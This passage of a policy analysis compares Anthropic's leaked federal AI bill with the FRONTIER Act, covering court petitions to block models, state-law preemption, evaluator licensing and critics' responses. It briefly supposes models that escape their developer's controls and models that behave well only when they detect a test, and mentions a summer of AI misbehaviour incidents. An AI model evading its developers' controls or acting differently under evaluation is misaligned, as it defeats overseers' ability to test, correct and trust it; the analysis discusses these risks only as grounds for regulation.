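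This answer is only partly convincing. Meeting the threshold shows that the harm would be large enough to count, but not how large. A risk of 60 deaths and a risk of 6 million both pass, and a judge should accept far more harm from blocking the model to prevent the second. A company's lawyers could also argue that Congress listed the harms it wanted the court to weigh, and included only those that weigh in the company's favor. The judge might reject that argument, but Commerce would have to spend time answering it during an emergency.

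Calvin's objection is also the easiest to address. One more clause could require the court to consider how likely and how large the harm would be if the model stayed available, and whether that harm would be reversible.

### Whether to block first or go to court first

Mowshowitz wanted a different procedure, in which the government would take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterward, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He noted that the government could already do this in practice, as it had with Fable 5, but in "a terrible ad hoc fashion" that damaged relations with allies and the reputation of American technology. He wanted the government to have a formal power to block a model, and the company to be able to challenge the block quickly in court.

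Some senators had considered the same approach. Rozen reports that in September a bipartisan group was debating a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Congress left for its pre-election break soon afterward, and the proposal had not moved forward by late October.

Cimino defended going to court first. He called the power to halt a model "substantial" and said it needed safeguards against abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard". But he said the bar couldn't be so high that nobody used the power when it was needed, and he wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency. He compared this to how the law already deals with urgent workplace-safety and chemical risks.

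The comparison with workplace safety is accurate in one important respect. Under the draft, Commerce has to petition a court over an imminent danger. Similarly, as Mowshowitz describes section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal district court to restrain imminently dangerous conditions and can't close the workplace directly.

But the secretary can also get a temporary restraining order without notifying the employer first. Mowshowitz called this the "take it down and we argue about it later" plan "with a fig leaf". If an inspector finds a trench about to collapse on three workers, a judge can order everyone out after hearing only from the government, and the employer can dispute the engineering later. Nobody has to show first that the collapse would kill more than 50 people, or weigh what the delay would cost the employer.

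Workplace-safety law is therefore a good precedent for Anthropic's choice of a court, but a poor one for the rest of the procedure. If Congress copied section 13 for AI, Commerce could get a short-term order on the day an evaluator reported an emergency. Cimino didn't name a chemical-safety law, so that half of his comparison is harder to check.

Mowshowitz also rejected the comparison on principle. Workplaces and chemicals involve "ordinary amounts of danger", he wrote, while a frontier model could cause permanent loss of control over the future. That danger would justify faster action, but it also makes a mistaken or corrupt order more tempting to defend, since an official can always say the stakes were enormous.

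Mowshowitz said he took the risk of abuse seriously, "especially abuse of threats". An official who can block a model without going to court may only need to threaten it. A phone call the week before a major release could be enough to win a concession on something unrelated, and no court would review it because there would be no order. The threat is much weaker if the official would have to convince a judge. Even so, Mowshowitz thought the draft looked like a choice to put Anthropic's business interests first.

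Anthropic has at least been consistent about wanting a court to decide. Its letter to Newsom proposed that California judges also be able to stop a model's release, its internal use or further work on it. Anthropic was asking for more government power than OpenAI, its main competitor. The recommendations OpenAI sent Newsom five days later did not support court orders to block risky models, Stanciuc reports.

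The best argument for some form of immediate order is that a mistaken block and a missed catastrophe don't do equal harm. Suppose a mistaken 30-day block costs a company and its users $300 million, and a missed catastrophe costs $10 billion. If a block would reliably prevent the catastrophe, it is worth imposing whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 3 percent. If the catastrophe would cost only $1 billion, the chance has to be above 30 percent. These numbers are invented and leave out the harm from political abuse, which could be large, but they illustrate why a judge might accept weak evidence for a short order against an enormous danger and demand much better evidence for a long one.

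Congress could combine the two approaches. Commerce could ask a judge for a temporary order on the same day, without first proving its whole case, and the order would expire after a week or two. A full hearing would follow, in which the court would weigh the harms on both sides without deferring to Commerce. Commerce would therefore need a judge's approval to block a model, and the temporary order would stop the company from releasing it while the court reviewed the petition. Anthropic's June framework already listed temporary orders as an option when catastrophe was imminent.

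## The leaked draft: which state laws it would override

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic helped pass all three state laws on frontier models. The company's draft would override most of what those laws require. Hashim reports that, after the leak, Cimino called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. It would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights alone, according to Stanciuc. In the statement that Mowshowitz reprints, Cimino said states could also keep their whistleblower laws and their common law on liability, the judge-made rules under which an injured person can sue. Ambiguous text would be read in the states' favor.

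This is much narrower than the preemption in GAAIA. Texas, for example, could probably keep its ban on AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material. It is less clear whether California could keep its law requiring AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office told the Washington Examiner that GAAIA would have overridden that law. Anthropic's draft might also override it, since a published summary is a public disclosure, unless the clause covers only disclosures about catastrophic risk.

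### What would be left of the three state laws

| Duty under state law | Would it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | No | This is public disclosure |
| Follow the published framework | Probably not | It depends on the duty to publish one |
| Report critical safety incidents | No | This is incident reporting |
| Undergo a yearly outside audit (Illinois) | No | This is third-party evaluation |
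| Send the state summaries of the risks from internal use (California) | Unclear | The summaries go to officials, not the public |
| File a statement of ownership and help pay for the oversight office (New York) | Unclear | Neither duty is mainly about safety, but the office would lose most of its work |
| Protect employees who report a serious danger (California) | Yes | The draft exempts whistleblower laws |
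| Answer lawsuits under existing law (all three) | Mostly | The draft keeps common-law liability but restricts court orders against a model |

Illinois would lose its annual audit requirement, which sets its law apart. The audits start in 2028, so they might never take place if Congress passed the draft in 2027. The federal replacement would be better in some ways, because evaluators would come every 180 days and would assess the models as well as the company's compliance. But the draft would take away the Illinois legislature's power to tighten the rules if the audits turned out to be lax.

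New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, while Anthropic's June framework allows 15 days. If Congress chose the longer deadline, officials might hear of an incident 12 days later than they would under the state laws. State officials would also lose their own right to the report. If a stolen model helped someone attack hospitals in New York, the state's new AI office might have to learn of the theft from the federal government.

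It is less clear whether the draft would override a state's requirement that a company follow its framework. A state could argue that following a framework is different from disclosing it. But winning that argument would gain the state little, because a company that no longer had to publish a state framework could withdraw it. The company would still have its federal safety plan, which Commerce would enforce.

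California has a better argument for its summaries of internal risks. Developers send these to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is not public disclosure in the ordinary sense. A developer could reply that Congress meant to replace the whole system of state reporting. If a judge found the text unclear, California should win under the rule favoring states.

However, that rule helps only when the text is unclear. If the draft plainly forbids states from requiring outside evaluation of frontier models, Illinois has no ambiguity to rely on. Even where the rule would help, a state might have to spend a year or more in court to find out, and an agency with a small staff could decide that the case wasn't worth pursuing.

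New York's idea of requiring companies to have a "kill switch" for their models is a safety rule and does not fit any of the three subjects, which are disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Cimino nevertheless included "regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model" among the state powers that the revised text should make clearer. The uncertainty may come from another part of the draft, which limits states' power to have a model turned off.

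### The bar on state orders to suspend a model

The draft would also ban state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws gives an official that power, so this ban would mainly affect future laws and courts' existing general powers.

Hashim thought stronger state laws were imminent, and Anthropic had backed court orders against dangerous models in California in a letter to Newsom the day before the leak. If Congress had passed the draft, California could not have used such orders.

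The two positions are compatible if Anthropic saw the California power as a stopgap until Congress created a federal one. Under its June framework, states would give up a function once Congress had taken it over. The value of that trade would then depend on how usable the federal power is, and under the draft, Commerce could block a model only after meeting a demanding test.

There is a good argument for having one authority decide. A company usually runs the same model for everyone and may train it in a single state. An order from one state judge to stop the training would therefore affect users in the other 49 states, who had no say in choosing the judge or the legislature that wrote the law. Two states could also issue conflicting orders, with one judge telling a company to shut a model down and another telling it to keep the model running for a hospital with a contract.

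Amodei has given a different reason for preferring a uniform process. In the December post that 凤凰网 translated, he argued that a sweeping power to block models can be less strict than it sounds, because an agency that can block whatever it likes never has to develop a rigorous procedure and may approve models too easily. He said an agency tends to be more careful when it must justify itself, for instance to a court. He acknowledged that this position can look like self-interest.

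This is a reason to make officials go to court, but it isn't an argument against state courts, because California's attorney general would also have to persuade a judge. To justify the bar, Anthropic has to rely on the argument that one state shouldn't decide for everyone else.

Because the bar applies to catastrophic-risk grounds, a state judge might still be able to suspend a model for harming children but not for helping someone start an epidemic. A state that wanted to stop a dangerous model would therefore have a reason to base its case on the smaller harm, and the company would answer that the real ground was catastrophic risk. The judge would have to settle that dispute before considering whether the model was dangerous.

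### Whether a court order would become harder to get

Calvin claimed that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model. Whether he is right depends on who asks for the order.

He is almost certainly right about state attorneys general. Suppose an engineer tells the attorney general of California that her company is about to release a model that can design a dangerous virus. Today the attorney general could sue, perhaps for public nuisance (conduct that endangers the public at large), and ask for an immediate order. A judge would usually consider whether the state was likely to win, whether irreparable harm was likely without the order, which side would suffer more, and what was best for the public. The state would not have to show that more than 50 people were at risk, and the judge would consider what might happen if the release went ahead.

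The state might well lose, because no one has been hurt yet, but under the draft it would have no chance of winning. State law would still protect the engineer from being fired, but the attorney general could only pass her warning on to Commerce, which would decide whether to go to court.

An injured person would be in a similar position. If a model contributed to 20 deaths, the victims' families could still sue the developer for damages, but they might also want a judge to stop the model before more people died. The developer could argue that an order to prevent a bigger attack would be a suspension on catastrophic-risk grounds, which only Commerce may seek, and 20 deaths alone would not meet Commerce's threshold.

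No statute today lets Commerce ask a judge to stop a model for being catastrophically dangerous. The draft would give it a clear legal claim, so it would not have to stretch nuisance law or export controls. If Commerce wanted to act and had strong evidence, it might get an order more easily than it could now.

Rijo reports, however, that the draft would let courts halt a model for only 45 days. An ordinary injunction can last until the end of a case, and a permanent one indefinitely. Forty-five days might be enough to repair a weak safeguard, but probably not to retrain a model that had learned to escape its developer's controls. Unless the court could renew the order, the company might be free to restart such a model before fixing the problem.

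Calvin's claim is therefore too broad if it covers Commerce, but right about everyone else. The draft would make the most difference when Commerce doesn't want to act. A worried state can currently try its own courts, but under the draft, a Commerce secretary who doubted the danger could keep any case from reaching court by not acting.

The bill could avoid this risk and still keep most of the benefit of a single national process. If Commerce received a warning and did nothing for, say, a week, a state attorney general could file the same petition in the same federal court, under the same test. This would stop any single official from keeping the evidence from a federal judge, without letting a state judge shut down a model for the whole country.

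### Anthropic's case for overriding state law

Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only in return for "a very strong federal standard". The company had repeated this position in June, while President Trump was urging Congress to supersede state AI rules, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Cimino wanted any preemption to be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and to result in a national policy generally stronger and broader than the states could achieve separately.

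This is a reasonable trade for disclosure and incident reports. One good report sent to one office is more useful than three slightly different ones, and a federal rule would protect people in the 47 states that have no such law. Cimino named these two subjects as suited to common federal standards, but he did not name outside evaluation, the third subject in the draft.

He also pointed out that preemption is common in American law, and gave nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as examples. Federal regulation is unusually strict in both areas. A company needs a federal license to run a nuclear reactor and federal approval to sell most high-risk devices.

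The Supreme Court has made preemption depend on how thorough the federal review was. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal law blocked a patient's lawsuit over a medical device that had gone through full review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it allowed a lawsuit over a device cleared through a much lighter process. Anthropic's draft would protect injured people more than the rule in *Riegel* does, because it keeps common-law liability. But it would not require federal approval before a model is released, so Cimino's examples support preemption for a stronger law than the one Anthropic wrote.

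He also made an argument about votes, saying that some members of Congress have "deep reservations" about passing a bill that does not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. There is plenty of evidence for this. Preemption was Obernolte's side of the deal with Trahan. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate negotiators who wanted a power to block models would also have overridden state AI laws.

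Preemption also loses votes, including some from Republicans. Chip Roy, a conservative representative from Texas, called it a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner.

The November elections weakened the argument further. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). They may still need Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who wants to displace state rules, so preemption could well be part of a final deal. But preemption is also the main concession safety advocates can offer, and Anthropic risked giving it up for little in return by putting it in a discussion draft alongside a weak system of evaluation.

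### Whether the federal standard was strong enough

Mowshowitz accepted Cimino's principle but thought the draft did not meet it. "This was not a 'very strong federal standard,'" he wrote. He thought promising to revise the clause was better than defending it, but still unacceptable.

The conditions Anthropic set in June support him. They called for a preempting law to match the strongest measures in the Advanced AI Framework, including possible government ratings for evaluators. Under the draft, evaluators would certify themselves.

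The draft also fails the condition that federal law should replace state law only for functions Congress has taken over. It would take away the states' power to set standards for evaluators without giving that power to Commerce. Returning it to the states, as Cimino suggested, would close this gap but also bring back some of the patchwork that companies complain about, because Illinois and California could then set different standards for the same evaluator.

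Bullock wrote in his LawAI analysis that a version of GAAIA with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". Anthropic's draft narrowed the preemption, but its changes to federal powers were mixed, since it added a way to block models but left out GAAIA's licensed auditors.

Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wanted any law that preempts state law to be able to evolve, and objected less to the draft's strength in 2026 than to what would happen later. The draft was rigid and also preempted state law. This combination is riskier than either alone, because a federal agency could not respond to new dangers and states could not add their own rules.

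Suppose that in 2028 researchers find that some models behave well whenever they detect a test, and that evaluators must examine a model's internal workings to catch this. New York's AI office could use its existing powers to require companies to report on the problem, and Illinois could amend its audit law. The draft would block both steps, and Commerce could not make evaluators change their tests, so any new requirement would have to come from Congress.

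An end date for the preemption, like GAAIA's three-year limit, would partly meet Purser's objection. States could act again if the federal rules had fallen behind, and companies would have a reason to support an update before the deadline. But three years is a long time at the pace of AI progress Anthropic expects. Letting the Commerce Department revise the rules would be faster, provided it used that power. If the federal rules only set a minimum, states could pass stricter ones without waiting for Commerce.

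## Whether the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act

The critics are mostly right that Anthropic's draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The act would give the government more control over evaluators, a faster way to stop a model and more power to update the rules. But Anthropic's draft would cover more models, and some of its critics preferred its provisions on dangers inside AI companies.

The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act. The entries for the draft rely mainly on accounts by Hashim, Stanciuc and Rijo, and a question mark means those accounts do not settle the point.

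| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | $500 million in revenue; any test based on spending (?) | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Evaluator standards | Evaluators register and certify themselves | Federal license, with minimum requirements set by rule |
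| Power to block | Federal court, if Commerce petitions | Secretary of Commerce |
| Grounds | Foreseeable and imminent risk from three listed dangers | "Present or impending" risk from a longer list |
| Burden of proof | Commerce must convince a judge who owes it no deference; exact standard (?) | "Adequate evidence" at a Commerce hearing; a court then checks that the final order is not arbitrary |
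| Length of a block | 45 days; renewal (?) | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Power to update the rules | None over evaluator standards or what counts as safe | Yes, but coverage thresholds can only go up |
| Company security | Has its own provisions; details (?) | Company describes its own measures |
| Containment failure | Has its own provisions; details (?) | Company must report any loss of control within 72 hours |
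| Automated AI research | Has its own provisions; details (?) | Nothing specific |
| State laws displaced | Disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, plus orders suspending a model | Disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |
| Penalties | Amounts blank or in brackets (?) | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day and prison for defying an order |

### Where the draft goes further

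The first row of the table may matter more than it seems to, because the secretary's emergency power in the U.S. House text applies only to frontier models. It would not cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even if that model could design a deadly virus. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could at least go to court over that model.

This gap is likely to grow. Suppose each year developers need only a third as many operations to reach the same level of ability. If a model took 2 × 10^26 operations one year, an equally capable model would take about 7 × 10^25 the next, and the FRONTIER Act would not cover it. The government could still use export controls or the other older, improvised powers that the bill was supposed to replace, because the bill's bar on other federal action also applies only to frontier models.

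The draft may also require evaluations of more companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $4 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework, but it would be too small to need a licensed evaluator. If the draft's evaluation duty starts at $500 million in revenue, an evaluator would have to assess that company's models and practices every 180 days.

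A well-funded company with little revenue might be exempt from the draft's main duties if the draft dropped the spending test that Quartz (2026) reported in Anthropic's June proposals. Such a company would probably also be exempt from most of the FRONTIER Act's duties, which apply only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue over three years.

Hashim prefers the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated research, but doesn't describe how they work. The FRONTIER Act addresses some of the same issues less directly. Its licensed evaluators would have to examine the risks from models used only inside a company, and report promptly if a model's new abilities overturned an earlier favorable finding. These duties could help detect some of the danger from automated research, but only after the research had produced a more dangerous model.

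### An evaluator finds a dangerous biological capability

Suppose both systems are fully running in 2029. On May 20, an evaluator finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The evaluator will finish its assessment on June 1, and the company plans to release the model on June 21.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must alert the secretary within 72 hours of determining that the danger is imminent. If it makes that determination on May 20, the warning arrives by May 23, and the secretary could issue a provisional order on May 25. Under Anthropic's draft, the 72 hours start when the assessment is complete, according to Bot Mutiny, so the warning might not arrive until June 4. Commerce would then have about two weeks to prepare a case and persuade a judge.

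The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary block only part of what a company does with a model. For example, an order could let vetted vaccine researchers use the model but keep it from the public, or allow a release once the company had added a particular safeguard. The order must state the conditions for lifting it, and if the company applies to have it lifted, the secretary has 14 days to answer. These limits reduce the harm a mistaken order would do, which weakens the case for requiring a court's approval first.

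They don't rule out that case. If the secretary followed the provisional order with a final one on July 9, the model could stay off the market until October 7 without any judge approving the decision, because a lawsuit would not normally suspend the order.

The FRONTIER Act protects the public more than Anthropic's draft here, mainly because of its wording. Its warning comes earlier, and the secretary can act alone and has less to prove. The difference would be smaller if judges handled petitions under Anthropic's draft within a day or two.

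Neither text would force Commerce to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, though, state attorneys general could sign up to receive evaluators' reports and emergency referrals, and if the secretary ignored the warning, one of them could ask a state judge to stop the release under general law. That lawsuit might well fail, but Anthropic's draft would forbid a state judge from suspending the model.

The comparison could be different in the first year or two after enactment. The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators might not have started work, so there might be nobody to discover the virus problem, while the draft's evaluators could already be working. But the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be available immediately, and the secretary could use it after a warning from an employee or the company itself.

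### A company hires the most lenient evaluator it can find

Suppose the company hires an evaluator that runs a standard set of tests for two weeks and reports no problems. Anthropic's draft would probably allow this, and Commerce would have no standards of its own for rejecting the work.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would first need a license, which requires an adequate plan for testing models. A senior member of its staff would have to certify that each report was accurate and that the evaluator was qualified and had no conflicts of interest. Each report would also have to describe any important limits on what the evaluator was allowed to see.

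The most useful protection may be the under secretary's power to order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" the first one's findings. The bill appears to let a different licensed evaluator do this. If the second evaluator found the virus problem in a week, the first would face questions about why it had not. The under secretary must also revoke an evaluator's license if new technology has made its methods obsolete. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether evaluators were independent of the industry.

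The FRONTIER Act is clearly stronger here, although a lenient evaluator could keep its license under it too. If the government had licensed only two evaluators, revoking one license would leave all the largest developers dependent on the other, so an official might prefer to tolerate mediocre work. The bill's standard also weighs benefits against risks, so an evaluator could approve a risky model without breaking any rule by being optimistic about its benefits.

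The draft may have one advantage over the FRONTIER Act, because people harmed by a careless evaluator might be able to sue the evaluator. The draft preserves common-law liability, and the published accounts don't mention any special protection for evaluators, while the FRONTIER Act shields licensed ones from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. But lawsuits are a weak substitute for licensing, because a licensing office can remove a bad evaluator before anyone is hurt. Bullock wrote of the Illinois audits that only the "uncertain prospect" of being sued would eventually discourage companies from hiring rubber-stamp auditors.

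### A state wants stricter rules two years later

Suppose Congress passes one of the two texts in 2027, and by 2029 New York thinks the federal rules are out of date. New York wants evaluators to test how AI agents behave in large groups, and wants its attorney general to be able to ask a state judge to halt a dangerous model.

Both bills would stop New York from requiring the group tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, the state could ask the under secretary to require them nationwide, which would take a public rulemaking and perhaps a year. Under Anthropic's draft, the state would have to persuade Congress to require them.

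The under secretary might not have unlimited discretion, either. Bullock notes that courts have recently been skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into general wording. A rule on testing methods should be fairly safe from legal challenge, because the FRONTIER Act expressly directs the under secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments. A rule that made companies follow every recommendation from their evaluators would be easier to challenge.

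The two texts differ more on court orders. Anthropic's draft would stop New York's judges from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, whatever law the state passed. The FRONTIER Act's equivalent bar applies only to federal officials, and court orders aren't among the three subjects on which it preempts state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes the Act's preemption as matched to "the governance functions the Act occupies". New York could therefore argue that its judges may still suspend a model, though a company could reply that stopping dangerous models is one of those functions, and a judge might agree.

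In some other cases a state would be better off under Anthropic's draft. The draft expressly leaves whistleblower laws to the states, so New York, for example, could protect AI company employees who report dangers. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention whistleblower laws. The draft also directs courts to resolve unclear wording in the states' favor, and the FRONTIER Act has no such rule.

The FRONTIER Act might also leave states free to regulate smaller models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that comes from a frontier model, so New York could argue that the state can still require disclosures about models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Current state laws use the same threshold as the bill, so New York would have to pass a new law with a lower threshold.

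Overall, the FRONTIER Act offers more protection in this case too, but by a smaller margin. Both texts would take away much of the states' power over frontier models. Much of the FRONTIER Act's advantage is that Commerce could update the federal rules, which helps little if Commerce doesn't update them.

### How the verdicts differ

Hashim concluded that the draft was "much weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, and that its improvements were one step forward against "two massive steps back". He thought the timing made this worse, because the FRONTIER Act's sponsors wrote their bill before a summer of incidents in which AI models misbehaved, when safety had much less political support. In his view, a new proposal in October should have been stronger than theirs.

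Mowshowitz's comparison was milder. He thought the draft and the FRONTIER Act were each better in some respects. But he also thought the draft was "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would displace so much state law.

These verdicts are compatible because they mostly rest on different comparisons. Hashim compared Anthropic's draft with the leading bill, while Mowshowitz, in his harshest judgment, compared it with current law. A bill can have a good federal system and still fail to improve on current law. Bullock had called GAAIA, the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, the best federal framework yet proposed but also "net-negative as written", because it would have displaced so many state laws.

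Whether the draft is better than nothing depends on what would happen if Congress didn't pass it. At first it might well be an improvement, because the federal government would get incident reports and regular evaluations, and Commerce would get a clear legal basis for going to court over a dangerous model. But the draft's disadvantages would grow each year that the states couldn't respond to new dangers. If stronger state laws were imminent, as Hashim believed, Congress would do better to wait. The draft would look more attractive if both Congress and the states were likely to do nothing for another five years.

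Hashim, Mowshowitz and Calvin all liked parts of the draft, but none preferred it to the FRONTIER Act. Cimino, whose job was to promote the draft, came closest to making a case for it. He warned, in remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, that officials could abuse the power to halt a model. Someone who worries more about a vindictive Commerce secretary than about a slow court could reasonably prefer Anthropic's draft on that point.

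### What depends on officials and judges

Some of the critics' claims are easy to check against the texts. For example, only one bill requires evaluators to have a license, and only one forbids state courts from suspending a model. Other claims are predictions. Bullock's warning that evaluators would compete to be lenient is plausible given who pays them, but the market for evaluators barely exists. The complaint that Commerce could almost never block a model assumes that judges would read "imminent" narrowly and move slowly.

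The comparison depends most on how the Secretary of Commerce would behave. A careful secretary with good technical staff could protect the public far better under the FRONTIER Act than under Anthropic's draft. Anthropic's draft is safer if the secretary is vindictive, because courts would review an order under the FRONTIER Act only after it had taken effect. The Act does limit repeated orders, and it lets companies sue if other officials try to restrict a model on the same grounds.

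If the secretary licensed every applicant and never issued an emergency order, the FRONTIER Act would at first do roughly what Anthropic's draft does, at least for the largest companies. Bullock doubted that Howard Lutnick would make AI safety a priority, but still thought it worth creating the "statutory bones" of a federal system in case political pressure grew later. After a serious incident, a new secretary could tighten the licensing rules within months under the FRONTIER Act, but would have to wait for Congress under Anthropic's draft.

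## How safety advocates, lawmakers and Silicon Valley responded

Politico published Anthropic's draft on a Friday. Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that by the following Tuesday the company, "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab," was on the defensive. The angriest critics wanted strict AI laws and had thought Anthropic did too. In Silicon Valley, the older complaint was nearly the opposite, that Anthropic used safety laws to hold back its competitors.

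### Safety advocates

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the draft made him "viscerally angry", Hashim reported. He worried mainly that courts would lose powers they already had. Among other advocates, Bullock wanted evaluators to need a license, Purser wanted rules that an agency could update, and Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to block a model before going to court.

They also worried that the draft could do harm without becoming law. Hashim thought the opportunity to pass AI legislation was "wide open" and that Anthropic's bill could close it. Congress rarely returns to a subject soon after legislating on it, so a weak law might use up the political pressure for a strong one.

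A draft can also weaken a bill that someone else wrote. Mowshowitz called Anthropic's text a possible "template or anchor" for negotiations. Before October, a senator who opposed requiring licenses for evaluators would have had to argue against licensing on its merits. Now such a senator can point out that the AI company best known for worrying about safety left it out. This would work even if Anthropic would have accepted licensing, because the other side has only the text to go by.

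The advocates disagreed about how far to compromise. In July, Bullock was willing to trade the three state laws for a strong federal equivalent, and he praised the FRONTIER Act highly. Mowshowitz wrote in October that Anthropic seemed content with a kind of compromise he would "now find unacceptable even if the terms were good". He said "now" because he thought the summer's incidents had moved the politics in favor of stricter rules.

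Which of them is right depends on how likely a better law is and how soon AI becomes dangerous. Suppose a deal available today would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a fifth, and a better law in two years would cut it by half. Leaving aside the risk in the meantime, waiting is better only if the chance of getting the later law is above 40 percent. If AI becomes dangerous within those two years, the chance has to be higher. But if the first law also overrides state rules and makes Congress less likely to act again, accepting it has a drawback that this calculation leaves out. States may pass stronger laws, which is a reason to hold out, though not for long if Anthropic's own forecasts of very fast progress are right.

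Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported cruder public criticism from unnamed critics, who called the proposal autocratic and said it would let technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts". This is partly a misunderstanding. As Tech Times UK pointed out, the figure of 50 people refers to harm that officials expect, so nobody would have to die before Commerce could go to court. The critics' objection to Anthropic proposing the limit was stronger, since a company that would be subject to the limit has an obvious interest in where Congress sets it.

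### Alex Bores and the Democrats in Congress

Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, was among the draft's public critics, according to Hashim. Bores had argued with Anthropic in 2025 about the act's fines.

When Anthropic's draft came out, Democrats in Congress had been arguing about GAAIA since June. Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to that bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The day after GAAIA's release, Lori Trahan went on Boston public radio to answer Democrats and advocacy groups who said it would fail to rein in AI companies, according to WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026).

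Democrats aligned with Trahan see preemption as a concession needed to win Republican votes for binding federal rules. Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, the two other Democrats who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, evidently accept some version of that compromise. The House Democratic Commission on AI had rejected GAAIA within hours.

In September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described senators of both parties as also divided over how far their bill should go. Gold still considered the bill the most likely vehicle for AI safety legislation in 2026. So when Anthropic's draft leaked, members of Congress had not settled how strict the federal rules should be or how much state law to give up for them, the two questions the draft raised most sharply.

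Rather different groups objected in June and October, partly because of how the bills were drafted. The preemption in Anthropic's draft is much narrower than in GAAIA, so consumer advocates had less to lose from it. Advocates who had spent two years getting SB 53 or the RAISE Act passed stood to lose nearly as much as under GAAIA, and would get weaker evaluators in return.

The draft could hurt Trahan's position with both parties. Republicans negotiating with her could ask why they should accept licensed evaluators and a strong Commerce Department if a leading AI company would settle for less. Democrats opposed to preemption could cite the draft as proof that companies want state laws gone more than they want federal ones. The second argument is unfair to Anthropic's stated position, which made preemption conditional on a very strong federal standard, but the draft's text gave it some support.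 That argument became more important after Democrats won the November elections, because a preemption bill will now need votes from Democrats who disliked GAAIA.

### The complaint from Silicon Valley

Critics in Silicon Valley accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules for its industry to suit itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging startups. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm where Martin Casado is a partner, had fought SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it expected the bill to hurt startups.

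Those attacks came a year or more before the leak and targeted Anthropic's politics or safety laws in general, so they weren't reactions to the October text. Readers can still check the charge against that text.

A startup would notice the draft's low computing threshold first. If a company rented chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, at $2 an hour per chip, reaching the draft's 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost roughly $14 million. Reaching the FRONTIER Act's 10^26 would cost about $140 million. Many more companies can afford $14 million, and algorithms and chips keep improving, so the draft's threshold would cover a growing number of fairly ordinary models.

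The effect on startups depends on what the draft requires of its lower tier of developers. The main duties start at $500 million in revenue, which few startups have. If the lower tier only had to publish a short report with each model, a company that can spend $14 million on training could probably afford it, but a requirement to hire an evaluator would be a real burden.

### Self-protection, or a burden on rivals

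Critics who wanted stricter rules accused Anthropic of protecting itself. Hashim and Mowshowitz both thought fear of the government had shaped the draft. An older accusation from Silicon Valley is that Anthropic wants regulation in order to hurt its competitors. The two criticisms seem to contradict each other, but each explains part of the draft.

| Provision in the draft | Fits self-protection? | Fits burdening rivals? |
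|---|---|---|
| Only Commerce may suspend a model, and only through a court | Yes | No, since rivals get the same protection |
| The judge must consider harm to the developer | Yes | No |
| State courts may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| Evaluators certify themselves | Yes, it keeps officials out | No, it makes compliance cheap for everyone |
| Threshold of 10^25 operations | No | Yes, it covers more companies |
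| Main duties start at $500 million in revenue | No | Partly, since it spares the smallest rivals |
| Injured people can still sue under common law | No | No |

The self-protection charge has more support. The bill requires considering the harm of an order but doesn't mention the harm of refusing one, and this provision is the hardest to explain as anything but self-protection. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake. A Tech Times UK headline put its annualized revenue at $65 billion. If one model brought in half of that, a 45-day block would cost the company about $4 billion. A sum like that could affect how carefully Anthropic's lawyers wrote the section on blocking, even if nobody there was cynical.

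However, a company that cared only about protecting itself could have written a much friendlier bill. Anthropic kept common-law liability, when it could have asked for immunity from lawsuits for any developer that passed an evaluation, much as the FRONTIER Act gives evaluators immunity from most suits over catastrophes. It also chose to include a power to block models, which would give Commerce clear legal authority that no statute gives it today.

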